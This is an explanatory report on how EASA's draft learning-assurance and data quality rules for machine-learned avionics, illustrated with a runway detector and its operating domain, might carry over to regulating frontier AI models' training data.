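# What aviation rules on machine-learning training data imply for regulating frontier AI models

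## How aviation approves software that learns from data

Aviation regulators approve aircraft and their equipment before they enter service, based on evidence from the manufacturer. Since 2020 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been working out what evidence to require when a component contains machine learning, which means its behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from a programmer's instructions. Much of this evidence concerns the training data. Under EASA's drafts, a manufacturer would show, among other things, that its data cover the conditions the component will meet in operation, that engineers can trace each data set to its sources, and that none of the final test data were used in training.

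Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, also learn their behaviour from training data, but they use far more of it and are not built for a single purpose. EASA's drafts set out in some detail what a developer should be able to prove about such data, which makes them a natural starting point for imposing similar duties on frontier developers. It is harder to tell whether those duties would work for frontier models, because EASA wrote them for narrow components and fitted them into an existing approval system.

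### Where conventional software approval breaks down

Suppliers of airborne software ordinarily follow DO-178C, a standard from the US body RTCA that its European counterpart, EUROCAE, issues as ED-12C. Both EASA and the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), accept it as a means of compliance, a way to show that a requirement is met. Engineers start with what the system must do, turn that into software requirements, and break those down until each is small enough to program. They then write the code. They must keep written records that trace every requirement to specific code and tests, and every piece of code back to a requirement. For example, if a requirement calls for a warning when the aircraft sinks below 500 feet with the landing gear up, a reviewer can ask to see the code that compares the altitude with 500 feet and the tests at 499 and 501 feet.

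Engineers also use the tests to measure structural coverage, which is a record of which parts of the code ran. Code that no test reached points to a missing test, a missing requirement or a function that nobody asked for, and someone has to explain it. For the most critical software, engineers must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

Little of this method works for a neural network. A network is a long series of arithmetic operations, and a training algorithm adjusts its numerical settings, the weights, until the outputs match a set of examples. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) describes where the method fails. The intended behaviour is implicit in the examples, so the usual hierarchy of "shall" statements stops short of the detail. Nobody can write down what a runway looks like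 in terms of pixels, which is why developers use machine learning for the task. The weights mean nothing to a human reader, so no one can trace a requirement to the weights that fulfil it. Every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can produce 100% structural coverage while revealing almost nothing about the network.

People often confuse randomness with the difficulty of knowing how a trained network will handle untested inputs. On its page, EUROCAE's working group on AI, *WG-114*, attributes "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to AI systems. Bezzecchi and colleagues give a more accurate description for the components now under discussion. They say that a trained network responds consistently to similar inputs, but that its logic comes from correlations in the data. An engineer can therefore repeat a test and get the same result without learning how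 the network will respond to inputs that nobody tried.

Regulators largely agree on the diagnosis. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* traces the problem to conventional techniques' assumption that a designer can explain every aspect of the design. The FAA's earlier *Certification Research Plan for AI Applications* noted that existing software practices contain no assurance requirements for learning from data.

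DO-178C is still useful for the program that carries out the network's arithmetic, which is ordinary software that developers can trace and test as usual. But the standard cannot catch a fault in the training examples. If the training images for a runway detector include hardly any wet runways at dusk, even flawless code will implement a network that misses them.

### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

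EASA's response is learning assurance, which Issue 02 of its *Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024) defines as the planned and systematic activity that gives adequate confidence that "errors in a data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected". The resulting component should meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, cope with inputs absent from its training data and withstand disturbances. The model is examined as one unit with the conventional software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs.

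Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V that descends from system requirements to code and rises through successive tests. EASA's version for machine learning is a W. It descends through data and training, rises to a check of the trained model, descends again while engineers turn the model into avionics software or hardware, and rises to a check of the finished product. A visual landing guidance system, which uses a camera to find the runway, is one of the concept paper's worked cases and a convenient example of these steps.

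The first step is to set requirements. The applicant writes a plan for learning assurance, then records the requirements that the surrounding system places on the component: performance, reliability, security, interfaces, and the ability to recognise inputs outside its intended conditions. Those conditions and their ranges form the operational design domain (ODD), which for a camera might include brightness and blur from vibration. The applicant also sets data quality requirements at this stage, before the main data collection. Specialists in the aircraft system and in the model review the ODD. If a new requirement emerges during data work or training, the safety engineers check whether it changes their assessment.

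The next step is data management. The applicant identifies data sources, collects data that match the ODD, and labels them, in this case perhaps by marking the runway in each image. It then cleans the data by harmonising units, filling in missing values, and deciding what to do with outliers. EASA wants all of this documented because cleaning can introduce errors, for instance when someone discards a rare but real observation as an outlier. To fill gaps in the collected data, the applicant may add synthetic data from a model or simulator, or altered copies of existing images. Finally, it divides the data into a training set for adjusting the weights, a validation set for comparing candidate models during development, and a test set reserved for verification.

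Before training starts, the applicant specifies the type of model, the learning algorithm, the loss function (the quantity that training tries to reduce), the hardware and software for training, and the performance it expects on each data set. It states a generalisation bound, a probabilistic limit on how much worse the model will do on unseen data than on the data used to develop it. It also confirms that the component will not keep learning in service, because EASA does not currently accept applications for components that do. Engineers then train a model, measure its performance on the validation set, change the settings or even the type of model, and repeat until performance is good enough. They keep the training curves and provide evidence that the process is reproducible.

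The applicant verifies the trained model using the test set. Besides measuring overall performance, the applicant tests the model against its written requirements, examines how much small changes in the training data or noise in the inputs alter the results, and tries conditions such as snow and fog. It also tests inputs from outside the ODD and adversarial cases, which the written requirements don't cover but which might still disrupt the component. If the results are poor, the engineers revise the data or the training settings. Once they have changed the model in response to test results, the test set may no longer count as independent, and they may need to assemble a new one.

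Once a model passes verification in the learning stage, engineers prepare it to run on an aircraft computer. During this implementation stage, they freeze the weights, remove the parts needed only for training, and convert the rest from the training framework's format to one the target computer can run. They may also switch to simpler arithmetic. If a change affects the model's behaviour, as removing weights may, the model goes back to the learning stage to be verified again. From this point on, the existing standards for airborne software and hardware apply again, with some gaps. For example, the hardware guidance does not cover some features of graphics processors.

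The applicant then runs the implemented model on the same test set and explains any difference from the earlier result. It repeats the stability and robustness tests, runs the component on its target computer, and runs it again inside its subsystem with the real sensors attached or represented. Finally, in what EASA calls "verification of verification", the applicant confirms that the earlier checks were thorough enough. Performance tests should have covered every pair of ODD parameters, and the test data should span the whole domain. Throughout, the applicant keeps the data sets and the tools that transformed them under version control, as it would source code, because the data now contain much of what used to be in a written specification.

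EASA labels most of the ways to meet these objectives "anticipated" means of compliance and expects research projects and industry standards to refine them. It also concedes that an applicant may be unable to meet every objective in full. The applicant should then reduce the remaining risk by other means, such as a monitor that checks the component's output and can switch to a conventional backup. These measures can compensate for incomplete learning assurance, but not for a weak safety assessment.

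### The data quality requirements

For a comparison with frontier models the central provision is objective DA-04. Under it the applicant specifies data quality requirements (DQRs) for all data that go into training, testing and verification. They have to cover at least the following:

- Relevance: the data bear on the task that the component will perform.
- Origin: the applicant can determine where the data came from.
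- Annotation: labelling follows stated rules.
- Form and precision: format, accuracy and resolution suit the task.
- Traceability: a record follows the data from their origin through every operation to their final use.
- Integrity: safeguards prevent corruption while the data are in storage, processing or transmission.
- Completeness and representativeness: the data cover the ODD and the component's requirements, in the proportions that operation will bring.
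- Independence: the training, validation and test sets are separate to a stated degree.

In its notes on how to comply, EASA adds timeliness, meaning confidence that the data will still apply during the period of use. The objective sets no thresholds for how many images an applicant must collect or what share of labels may be wrong. The applicant proposes figures that suit its own component, defends them, and shows that the data meet them. A regulator can work this way when each component has a defined function and the regulator examines each application individually.

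The process described above assumes that the applicant trains its own model. EASA has separate rules for models taken from a supplier or an open-source project, and the difference matters for any general-purpose model. For these models, DA-04 applies only to the test data, which the applicant must still assemble for its own ODD. The applicant may rely on the supplier's documentation for most of the training objectives, so even in aviation, the only evidence about the original training data may be what the supplier chose to record. If that documentation is insufficient, the objectives apply after all. The applicant should also analyse the model functions it does not use and prepare to deactivate them. If it trains the acquired model further for a new task, the data objectives cover the additional training data.

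### Assurance levels

How much of this an applicant has to do depends on the component's assurance level, which is the degree of rigour regulators require given how bad its failure would be. For airborne equipment, the development assurance levels run from A, where failure could be catastrophic, through B (hazardous), C (major) and D (minor) to E, where failure has no effect on safety. Air traffic systems have parallel scales. Depending on the level, EASA may require an applicant to satisfy an objective with independence, require it without independence, or leave it to the applicant's discretion. Data quality requirements can also tighten as criticality rises. EASA expects strict separation of the data sets for a high-criticality component, but might tolerate some overlap between the test data and the rest for a low-criticality one.

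For airborne components that learn from labelled examples (supervised learning), EASA will at first accept nothing above level C on this scale, because experience is limited and methods for some of the hardest objectives do not exist yet. For components that learn from unlabelled data (unsupervised learning), the limit is level D. Designers can often argue that an item deserves a lower level because the system around it would contain its failures, but EASA does not allow this reduction for items inside a machine-learned component, so designers cannot use it to avoid the limits.

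Assurance levels are largely independent of EASA's "AI levels", which describe how much authority the machine is given: Level 1 for assistance to a human, Level 2 for human-AI teaming and Level 3 for advanced automation. A system that only advises a pilot may still be safety-critical if bad advice could lead to an accident.

### What is binding and what is not

None of the documents that set out learning assurance is legally binding. The binding law is the EU's Basic Regulation on civil aviation (Regulation 2018/1139) and the rules under it, which apply to a component whether or not it contains machine learning. Two of those rules, on information security, apply to training data because EASA counts data poisoning (deliberate tampering with data during development) among the risks that organisations will have to manage under them.

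Concept Paper Issue 02, from March 2024, is preliminary guidance that, by its own description, "does not constitute at this stage definitive or detailed guidance". It can still acquire practical force in a particular project if EASA refers to it in a Certification Review Item, a document that records how the agency and an applicant will settle a novel question. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA has already worked in this way with several manufacturers and equipment suppliers. An applicant under such an arrangement could hardly treat the paper's objectives as optional, even though no legislator has adopted them.

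EASA took the first step towards formal rules on 10 November 2025, when it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. The full title refers to "detailed specifications and associated acceptable means of compliance and guidance material" on AI trustworthiness (Czech CAA, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). EASA's page for the proposal presents it as a response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Comments closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA had yet to respond to them in September, and that a second proposal will apply the general framework to particular fields of aviation. Even if the proposal were adopted, not all of it would be compulsory, because an acceptable means of compliance is one recognised way to satisfy a rule and an applicant may propose another.

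EASA (2026) published Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper as a consultation draft on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds symbolic AI, Level 3 systems and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. EASA (2026) still called it "Proposed Issue 03" in its paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities.

The industry standard for machine learning in aviation is late. Since 2019 a joint committee of EUROCAE and the US-based standards body SAE International has been writing ED-324/ARP6983, which is meant to do for machine learning what DO-178C does for ordinary software. The committee's August 2025 slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), listed June 2026 as the publication target and reported about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. In late October 2026 EUROCAE still listed the document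 as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026 and supporting reports due in mid-2027. The first issue will cover only models that learn from labelled data before deployment and then stay fixed, up to level C.

The standard will still be disputed after it is published. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA worries that the standard will arrive too late to support its rulemaking, while the FAA objects that it puts too much weight on the development process and too little on evaluating the finished product. The FAA's objection challenges the basis of any rule about training data. If tests on the finished model could settle whether it is safe, evidence about its data would add little, so EASA's position makes sense only if one believes that tests leave too much unexamined.

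### The FAA's approach

The FAA, by contrast, learns from individual applications before it writes general guidance. Its roadmap, first released in August 2024, starts from the principle that existing safety requirements apply to AI except where they prove inadequate. The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in operation, from "learning" AI, which adapts, and early approvals will concern the fixed kind. In the leading case, Collins Aerospace replaced a computationally heavy algorithm for recommending cruise altitudes with a compact neural network, at level D because the pilot remains free to ignore the advice. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, report that the company gave the FAA a description of the network and its ODD, an explanation of how it had collected and curated the training data, and test results. The two sides then recorded an agreed method of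 compliance in an Issue Paper, which the FAA uses for novel questions in a single project. The FAA also expects applicants to write requirements and supply evidence for six characteristics. Five concern the model itself: its precision, behaviour, expected error, level of confidence and sensitivity to changes in the input. The sixth, data completeness, means that the data used to build the model must cover the valid range of inputs. Evidence about data thus has a role in both systems, though a smaller one in the American system.

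### How developers train a frontier model

Developers build a frontier model in two broad stages. In pre-training, the model receives enormous quantities of text, and often images and other material, and learns to predict what comes next. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually follows more probable. Nobody needs to label the text, because the correct next token is already in it. Developers control pre-training mainly by choosing and filtering the sources and by setting the data mixture, which is the proportions of web text, code, books, synthetic text and other kinds.

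According to its 2025 technical report, Alibaba's Qwen team pre-trained its openly available Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects. The companies with the most capable models generally keep such figures confidential.

Post-training turns this text predictor into a usable product. Developers train the model further on examples of good answers, then on judgements about which of two answers is better, and increasingly by reinforcement learning on tasks with a checkable result, such as mathematical problems or programs that must pass tests. Post-training uses much less human-written data than pre-training, but that data strongly influences how the model behaves. In reinforcement learning, the model produces part of the training material during training, by attempting the tasks. A program or another model assigns the rewards that determine which attempts the training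 reinforces.

EASA's guidance fits neither stage well. Pre-training uses data without human labels, so the nearest category is unsupervised learning, which EASA confines to level D. Issue 02 does not cover reinforcement learning, which is added only in the draft of Issue 03. EASA also places large language models, which include most frontier models, in a part of its AI roadmap that Issue 02 does not yet cover. An aviation regulator applying its current guidance would therefore have little basis for approving a frontier model in a critical function, even without considering the quantity of data.

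Even so, some of the requirements in DA-04 make sense whatever the model is for. Any developer can record where data came from and protect them from corruption. Relevance, completeness and representativeness, however, can be judged only against a stated use, and a general-purpose model has no single use. Independence of test data falls in between, because it is simple to define but hard to maintain when the training set includes much of the public web. Which of these requirements could bind the developers of frontier models, and what would a developer have to show to meet them?

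## The operating domain that the data must match

Two of the data quality requirements, completeness and representativeness, describe how well a data set matches a stated set of conditions. In *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024) judge completeness against the operational design domain (ODD), and representativeness against the range and distribution specified for each of its parameters. Until someone has written the ODD down, nobody can say whether a data set has either property.

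LARD, a public data set built by Cappi and colleagues, contains 12,212 synthetic training images of runways as seen from a landing aircraft. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) compared those images with a written ODD for a runway detector and found that only 7,868 of them, about 64%, lay inside it. The team removed the rest before training. The removed images were good pictures of runways, but they showed the runway from positions or angles outside the ODD's stated ranges. With a wider ODD, the team could have kept them but would have had more conditions to cover.

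### How engineers build the domain

The operational design domain (ODD) comes from a standard for self-driving cars, and EASA adapted it for machine-learned components. Under EASA's objective CO-04, the applicant first describes who will use the whole system, what tasks they will share with it, and in which scenarios and within what limits they will use it. The scenarios should include cases where the system does not perform as expected. This description yields an operational domain for the whole system.

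Under Objective DA-03, the applicant then lists the machine-learned component's own parameters and traces each one to the system-level parameter it came from, if there is one. Some, such as the contrast of a camera image, have no system-level counterpart because they belong to a sensor. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) sorts the parameters into environmental ones such as rain and dust, operational ones such as altitude and pitch, and those that describe the health of the system. The health parameters determine whether the component must keep working when, for example, a sensor has failed.

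Every parameter needs a range or a list of permitted values and, where it matters, a distribution. The component's range can be narrower than the system's, which lets engineers confine the model to conditions where it performs well enough. Occasionally they make it wider, because training slightly beyond the boundary can improve performance near it. They also have to record when the permitted range of one parameter depends on the value of another.

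Under objective DA-07, specialists in the surrounding system and in the component review the parameters, ranges and dependencies for correctness and completeness. They also check the parameters that people define in words, such as weather or season. The review matters because data checks cannot expose a mistake in the ODD itself. Kaakai and colleagues give the example of a take-off component whose ODD stops at Mach 0.4, a speed that heavy cargo aircraft often exceed on take-off. If the designers had not meant to exclude such aircraft, they would discover the missing requirement only in operation, even if the data set covered the written ODD perfectly.

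Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) argue in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* that expert-written ODDs for complex systems are often incomplete, and that some dependencies, such as those involving weather, are almost impossible to define beforehand. They propose deriving the domain from recorded conditions instead, counting a new condition as inside the domain if it lies close enough to the recorded ones. This can capture dependencies that nobody thought to write down. However, a domain derived from the training data will match that data, so a check on the training data would need records collected separately from real operations.

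### A worked example: the runway detector

For a visual landing guidance system, EASA lists altitude, glide slope, lateral deviation, distance to the runway, time of day and weather as the main operating parameters, and adds brightness and contrast for the camera. The table gives the numerical values that Cappi and colleagues permit for a similar list of parameters, with examples of how an aircraft could check each one.

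| Parameter | Permitted values | Possible check in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the aiming point | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles | Satellite positioning |
| Altitude | Whatever gives a vertical path angle of 2.2° to 3.8° | Satellite positioning |
| Lateral path angle | Up to 4° either side of the centreline | Satellite positioning |
| Time of day | Daylight | Clock |
| Visibility | Clear, with no cloud or precipitation | Weather report |
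| Runway type | Standard threshold stripes, fully visible, only one runway in position for landing | Airport database |

The aiming point is a marked spot about 300 metres beyond the start of the runway. Cappi and colleagues also allow the aircraft to roll or yaw by up to 10° either way and pitch down by up to 8°.

The permitted altitude depends on the distance from the aiming point. At three nautical miles, the permitted path angles correspond to heights between about 700 and 1,200 feet above the runway, and at one nautical mile to about 230 to 400 feet. An aircraft at 300 feet is therefore inside the domain at one mile and far below it at three. If engineers ignored this dependency and wrote down separate ranges for distance and altitude, they would admit many combinations that no normal landing produces, and then have to collect data for them.

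Cappi and colleagues settled the list over several rounds. They note that a full description of weather, terrain and infrastructure "could be infinite depending on the level of details", so they began with the geometry of a landing. They then found that an object detector cannot by itself choose between parallel runways, and restricted the domain to cases with a single candidate runway. Last, they limited it to clear daylight because Google Earth Studio, the tool they used to generate images, could not simulate bad weather or realistic nights. Fitting the domain to the available data in this way is legitimate as long as the people who design and fly the aircraft know about the restriction, because there is no evidence that the detector works in fog.

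Two years later, much the same group revised the ranges in *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026), reporting that the original sampling had produced unrealistic landings. The permitted roll now depends on distance from the runway threshold: up to 30° beyond 4,500 metres, 15° between 4,500 and 2,500 metres, and 10° closer in. The first data set covered only airports with a single runway, although airports with two or more handle 80% of commercial traffic. The new one covers 260 airports of both kinds, but still only in good weather. Map providers place the same runway a few metres apart, so an aircraft position near the domain's boundary can fall inside it with one provider's images and outside it with another's. The group therefore added a tolerance band around the domain and labelled the runways in that band separately.

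### Monitoring the domain in operation

An ODD also sets the conditions outside which the system should stop relying on its model. EASA expects the system to monitor whether its inputs stay within the ODD, in both range and distribution (objective EXP-05), and to record the results (EXP-08). The range and distribution checks catch different problems. Suppose the engineers assumed that a tenth of landings would take place at dawn, but half do. Every landing is within range, yet the performance figures from testing no longer describe how the system performs in service.

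Dario and colleagues tested three kinds of monitor on a small runway detector, using 2,212 synthetic test images. Without a monitor, the detector missed or misplaced the runway in 20.2% of the images, by a strict standard of accuracy. A monitor that compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the ODD reduced undetected errors to 15.6% of the images, but it also rejected 15.9% of the images even though the detector had handled them correctly. Adding a monitor for unusual image properties and another for unusual activity inside the network reduced undetected errors to 10.5% of all images and raised wrongful rejections to 31.1%. The team considers such losses of availability too high for safety-critical use.

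A monitor can check only the parameters it can observe. When Dario and colleagues added artificial fog or blur to the images, the position monitor could not react, because the aircraft was still where it should be and the data set contained no weather data. The image monitor did react, but under heavy blur it rejected every image, including the 38% in which the detector still found the runway. Better engineering should improve these results, since the monitors were simple and the detector was small. However, the task had only a handful of measurable parameters, which is close to the best case for the method.

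### Attempting the same for a general-purpose model

Engineers can apply the method to the images in EASA's landing example because a few physical quantities, most of which instruments can measure, account for much of the variation that matters. A general-purpose model would need a similarly short list of quantities. The number of possible inputs is a poor explanation for why the method might fail for a chatbot. The landing example takes colour images of 512 by 512 pixels, and the number of different images of that size has about 1.9 million digits. The number of different 1,000-token texts drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000 is far smaller, with about 5,000 digits.

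Here is an attempt for a chatbot that is open to the public.

| Parameter | Permitted values | Possible check in use |
|---|---|---|
| Language | A list of supported languages | Language-detection software |
| Length of conversation | Up to a fixed number of tokens | Counting |
| Subject | No exhaustive list | Rough classification |
| Kind of help wanted | No exhaustive list; users invent new kinds | Rough classification |
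| User's knowledge and circumstances | No limit | Only what the user reveals |
| What the user does with the answer | No limit | None, in most cases |

As with distance to the runway, a developer can state limits for a conversation's language and length, collect data across that range and detect when a conversation goes beyond it. Aviation has similar parameters. For example, EASA notes that representative data for a speech system should reflect its users' accents.

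The list does not work for the subjects of questions. A developer could divide subjects into a thousand categories and add one called "other", but "other" has no boundary, and the categories have no order. If a runway detector works at path angles of 3.0° and 3.2°, an engineer has some reason to expect it to work at 3.1°. A model's success with questions about tax law and cooking gives no comparable reason to expect success with toxicology, because toxicology does not lie between them on any scale.

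The chatbot cannot observe the user's circumstances. A nurse, a novelist and a person in crisis may all ask in identical words how much of a painkiller is dangerous. The right answer depends on who is asking, so the user's circumstances belong in the domain as a parameter, but no monitor can determine them from the input. The developer also cannot specify the distribution before release, because people find uses for a new model that the developer did not foresee.

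A coding agent, which is a model that edits files and runs commands to complete a programming task, looks more promising. Its operator can list the programming languages, the operating system, the maximum size of the codebase, the available tools and the permitted network connections. Ordinary software can enforce most of these limits. But the limits describe the agent's environment and reveal little about its task. A request to make a failing test pass might concern a recipe website or an infusion pump, even with the same language, codebase size and permissions.

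The agent also changes its surroundings. It installs packages, reads documentation that strangers wrote and runs code it has just produced, so after an hour it may be working in conditions that nobody listed at the start. Restricting its permissions is still worthwhile because it limits the damage from a mistake, but it does not give the developer a set of conditions to compare with trillions of tokens of training data.

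Aviation has a milder version of the same problem. Dario and colleagues observe that engineers mostly use machine learning because they cannot fully specify the operating domain. For the runway detector, they specify the circumstances in which the camera takes a picture and leave the content of the picture mostly unspecified. The circumstances in which someone uses a chatbot reveal very little, and almost everything that matters is in the content of the conversation.

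### Large language models in EASA's drafts

EASA has so far mostly deferred addressing language models. Its roadmap classes them as hybrid AI, a category for combinations of techniques, and Issue 02 of its concept paper leaves that category for later. The formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, covers supervised and unsupervised learning, and Aviación al Día reports that EASA expects to extend it to generative models later. EASA says Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper completes the technical scope planned in the roadmap.

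Aviation companies are already looking at narrow uses of large language models. At an EASA event, the Lufthansa Group presented its investigation of a troubleshooting assistant based on one. Although the underlying model may be general-purpose, the product is narrow enough that engineers could plausibly write an ODD for it, covering the aircraft types, the maintenance manuals, the categories of fault and the qualifications required of its users.

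### Three possible responses

A regulator could accept that division and define the domain for each application. The company that deploys a model would write the ODD for its product, and the model's developer would supply supporting evidence. A bank, for instance, could list the products, languages and transactions that its chatbot handles and pass everything else to an employee. The best argument for this approach is that the deployer knows how the model will be used and can restrict that use. The approach also follows aviation practice, since EASA already expects an applicant that acquires a model from a supplier to assemble test data for its own ODD. EU law draws a related distinction between AI systems with an intended purpose and general-purpose models.

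This approach is weak because a large part of the risk lies outside any such application. When a developer offers its own chatbot to everyone, there is no deployer with a narrower purpose. Even when the product is narrow, the underlying model keeps its general capabilities. EASA expects applicants to prepare to deactivate functions of an acquired model that they do not use, but the bank cannot switch off a frontier model's knowledge of chemistry, because that knowledge is not in a separate module. The bank has to rely on filters, which will make errors of both kinds, as the runway monitors did. Someone who obtains the model directly can ignore the bank's restrictions.

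Defining the domain by hazard would address that gap. The regulator would name areas in which a capable model could cause severe harm, such as biology and cyber attacks, and require evidence about each of them whatever the model's intended use. Aviation safety assessment likewise starts from the failures that would matter most. The list of hazards can be short even though a model's possible uses are endless, and developers can check their data for specific hazards. A developer cannot show that its training data cover everything users will ask, but it can search the data for detailed instructions on making a pathogen more transmissible. It would then have to show that its search was complete, rather than that the data cover the whole domain.

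However, the boundaries of a hazard are hard to draw. Research on how a virus enters human cells can help both vaccine designers and people who want to make the virus more dangerous. Representativeness also loses much of its meaning, because an attacker chooses the question most likely to work, so the frequency of such questions in ordinary use is a poor guide to the risk. The approach also leaves out everyday failures, such as wrong medical advice or a faulty payroll program, and any hazard the regulator failed to list.

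The remaining option is to drop the operating domain and regulate by testing the finished model. Supporters can cite the FAA's complaint that the draft industry standard gives too little weight to evaluating the finished product. They can also cite tests of the runway detector, which still made many errors after a monitor had removed the images outside the ODD, so matching the data to a domain had not made it reliable. Testing the model also means the regulator doesn't have to inspect confidential training data.

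But a test result needs a domain as well. A score of 95% on a set of test questions predicts performance in service only if those questions resemble the ones users will ask. Whoever selects the questions therefore chooses a domain, usually without writing it down or having anyone review it. The take-off component, for example, could pass every test up to Mach 0.4 and still fail in a cargo aircraft. A general-purpose model has more of these gaps, and they are harder to notice.

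Application domains work for products with a bounded use, and hazard domains are better suited to the model itself. Both require testing, but the results are hard to interpret unless the tester states which conditions the tests covered.

### An obligation that could be written

A rule that required a frontier developer to show that its training data are complete or representative, without further qualification, would have no definite meaning. The developer could satisfy it by choosing a convenient domain after the fact. A workable rule would attach the duty to a written domain and divide it between the parties:

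1. A company that deploys a frontier model in a use where failure could cause serious harm writes an operating domain for that use. For each parameter it gives the permitted values, the dependencies on other parameters and the method of checking it in service. Specialists in the field of use review the document, and the product hands over to a person or a conventional system when an input falls outside the domain.
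2. The developer of the model gives that company the evidence it holds about training data and test results relevant to the domain, and states where it has none. The deployer covers the gaps with its own tests or narrows the domain.
3. For the general-purpose model itself, the developer reports against a list of hazards that the regulator maintains. With each test result it states the conditions tested, including languages, tools and length of interaction.
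4. Neither party describes data as complete or representative without naming the domain to which the claim refers.

An inspector could check the first duty without seeing any training data. The inspector would sample recorded inputs from the product and ask the deployer whether each one lies inside the written domain. If the deployer cannot answer for a substantial share, the domain is too vague to support any claim about the data, and the deployer has to narrow the product until it can answer.

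## Measuring whether data are complete and representative

After writing an ODD, an applicant must still show that its data match the ODD. In objective DM-07, EASA asks for checks throughout data management. Two of the anticipated means of compliance, DM-07-1 and DM-07-2, deal with completeness and representativeness, which EASA treats as prerequisites for any assurance about performance on unseen inputs.

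The EU funded a €1.475 million project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to research how to do this. From May 2022 to May 2024, three organisations tested candidate methods: LNE, the French national testing laboratory; Airbus Protect, a risk-management subsidiary of Airbus; and Numalis, which makes software for checking neural networks. The team defined the two properties in slides that EASA (2024) presented at a public conference, but the definitions don't specify how much coverage is sufficient or how closely the distributions must match.

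### Counting examples in each part of the domain

The most direct check of completeness is to divide the ODD into cells and count the examples in each. Engineers split the range of each operating parameter into intervals, and each combination of intervals is one cell. For a runway detector, ten intervals of distance and ten of path angle give 100 cells, and an empty cell might mean that no image shows the runway from two miles away on a steep approach. EASA calls the cells hypercubes because there are usually more than three parameters, and it lets the applicant choose how finely to divide each parameter.

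The number of cells grows quickly with the number of parameters. Six parameters with ten intervals each give a million cells, which would take 30 million examples to fill at thirty per cell. Twelve parameters give a trillion cells and would take 30 trillion examples. Thirty per cell is a modest target, because if a model handles thirty randomly chosen test examples from a cell without a mistake, a tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that its error rate in that cell is below about 10%.

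These totals also apply only if engineers can choose which cell each example falls into, as they can with a simulator. If they collected 30 million examples at random, with every cell equally likely, nearly half the cells would have fewer than thirty. They would need about 65 million for every cell to be likely to reach thirty. Real flights are spread much less evenly across the cells. If one landing in ten million falls into a particular cell, engineers would have to record about 300 million landings to get thirty examples of it.

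Engineers can reduce the number of examples needed by removing impossible combinations, such as a normal approach at 300 feet three miles from the runway, and by checking parameters in pairs. Twelve parameters form 66 pairs with 100 cells each, and because every example counts towards all 66 pairs, a few thousand well-chosen examples can put thirty in every cell. But a fault may occur only when three conditions combine, such as low sun, a wet runway and a steep approach, and a data set can cover every pair without including that combination.

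Another method, graph-based analysis, starts with single parameter values and adds conditions until it finds combinations with too few examples. It reports the most general gap, so if a data set has no images at dusk, the engineer sees "dusk" instead of a list of every distance and angle missing at dusk. The MLEAP team found the method best suited to a small number of parameters with named categories, and its results depend on how many examples the engineer decides are enough.

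A regulator would also have to specify what it means by completeness. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) describes a common measure from data management, the share of records with no missing values. A table of daytime landings with every field filled in would score 100% on that measure, even if the aircraft also had to land at night.

### Comparing distributions

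For representativeness, EASA wants evidence that the data were sampled independently and in the right proportions. Independence matters because a thousand frames from one video of a landing contain much less information than a thousand images from different landings. For measurable quantities such as altitude, time of day or image brightness, EASA suggests standard statistical tests of whether two distributions match.

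The chi-square test compares the number of examples in each category with the number expected. Suppose flight records show that 50% of landings take place around midday, 20% in the morning, 20% in the afternoon and 10% at dawn or dusk. A data set of 1,000 images has 560, 200, 200 and 40 in those categories. For each category, the engineer squares the difference between the actual number and the number expected from the records, then divides by the expected number. The results, 7.2, 0, 0 and 36, add up to 43.2. A data set drawn at random from real landings would give a total above 7.8 one time in twenty, so this one does not match the records.

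The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is a similar check for continuous quantities such as altitude. It compares the share of examples below each altitude in the data with the share in the reference distribution, and takes the largest gap. With 1,000 examples, a gap of more than about four percentage points would count as a mismatch.

Both tests depend heavily on the number of examples. In the landing example, a data set of only 100 images with the same proportions would score 4.3 and pass. But if the records split evenly between two categories, a data set of ten million examples with 50.1% in one of them would fail, although the difference would hardly affect how the model performs. At the scale of frontier training, almost any data set would fail a comparison with real use, so a regulator would learn more from the size of the differences than from a pass or fail.

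Testing parameters separately can also miss errors in how they combine. A data set might have the right share of dusk images and the right range of distances, yet contain no dusk images taken close to the runway. Even together, a few measured quantities may not describe photographs in enough detail. EASA notes that nobody can list every possible background.

EASA also suggests a more general method, a distribution discriminator, which is a function that takes a data set and returns the probability that it comes from the intended distribution. The applicant checks that the function gives high scores to data from inside the domain and low scores to data from outside it. This works with any type of data, and the only label each example needs is whether it came from inside or outside the domain. But the applicant has to supply both kinds of example, and a discriminator that correctly gives foggy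 images low scores may still give high scores to images with a camera fault missing from the examples.

With so many tests available, an applicant could try several and report the one its data passed. EASA therefore asks applicants to set their requirements for the method before they choose it.

### Images and speech in the MLEAP experiments

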